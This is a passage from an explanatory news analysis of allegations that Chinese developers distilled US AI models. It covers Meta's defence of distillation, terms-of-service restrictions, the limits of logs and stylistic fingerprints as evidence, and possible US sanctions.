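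Some of the defence comes from the United States, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called distillation an important principle of the open-source ecosystem and warned that restricting it would put the country at a disadvantage, according to The Indian Express. Meta releases open models, so it has an interest in this too. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion settlement Anthropic had agreed to pay authors over its own use of their books. The comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic is being consistent, but not to whether its logs are accurate.

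Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the fingerprinting methods can settle this disagreement, because a trace of a teacher's style does not show how much of the student's ability came from that teacher.

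Distillation is not in itself illegal, as The Straits Times notes, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's contain a similar restriction. Anthropic's February post therefore alleges breaches of its terms of service and of its ban on access from China. Logs may be enough to support that complaint, since opening a fraudulent account breaks the rules whatever the user does with the replies. An accusation that a particular model contains stolen capabilities requires evidence about how the model was trained, and logs are usually weakest as evidence of training.

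As of December 2026, no court appears to have published a decision weighing stylistic fingerprints, identity claims or usage logs as proof of distillation. The evidence has instead gone to legislators, through OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's letter, and to officials. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

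In a lawsuit, a court may be able to order a developer to produce its training data and earlier checkpoints, which investigators have lacked in every one of these disputes. Sanctions would not necessarily give investigators that access. On 23 July Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. The government could take either step using evidence that neither the accused company nor the public has seen.
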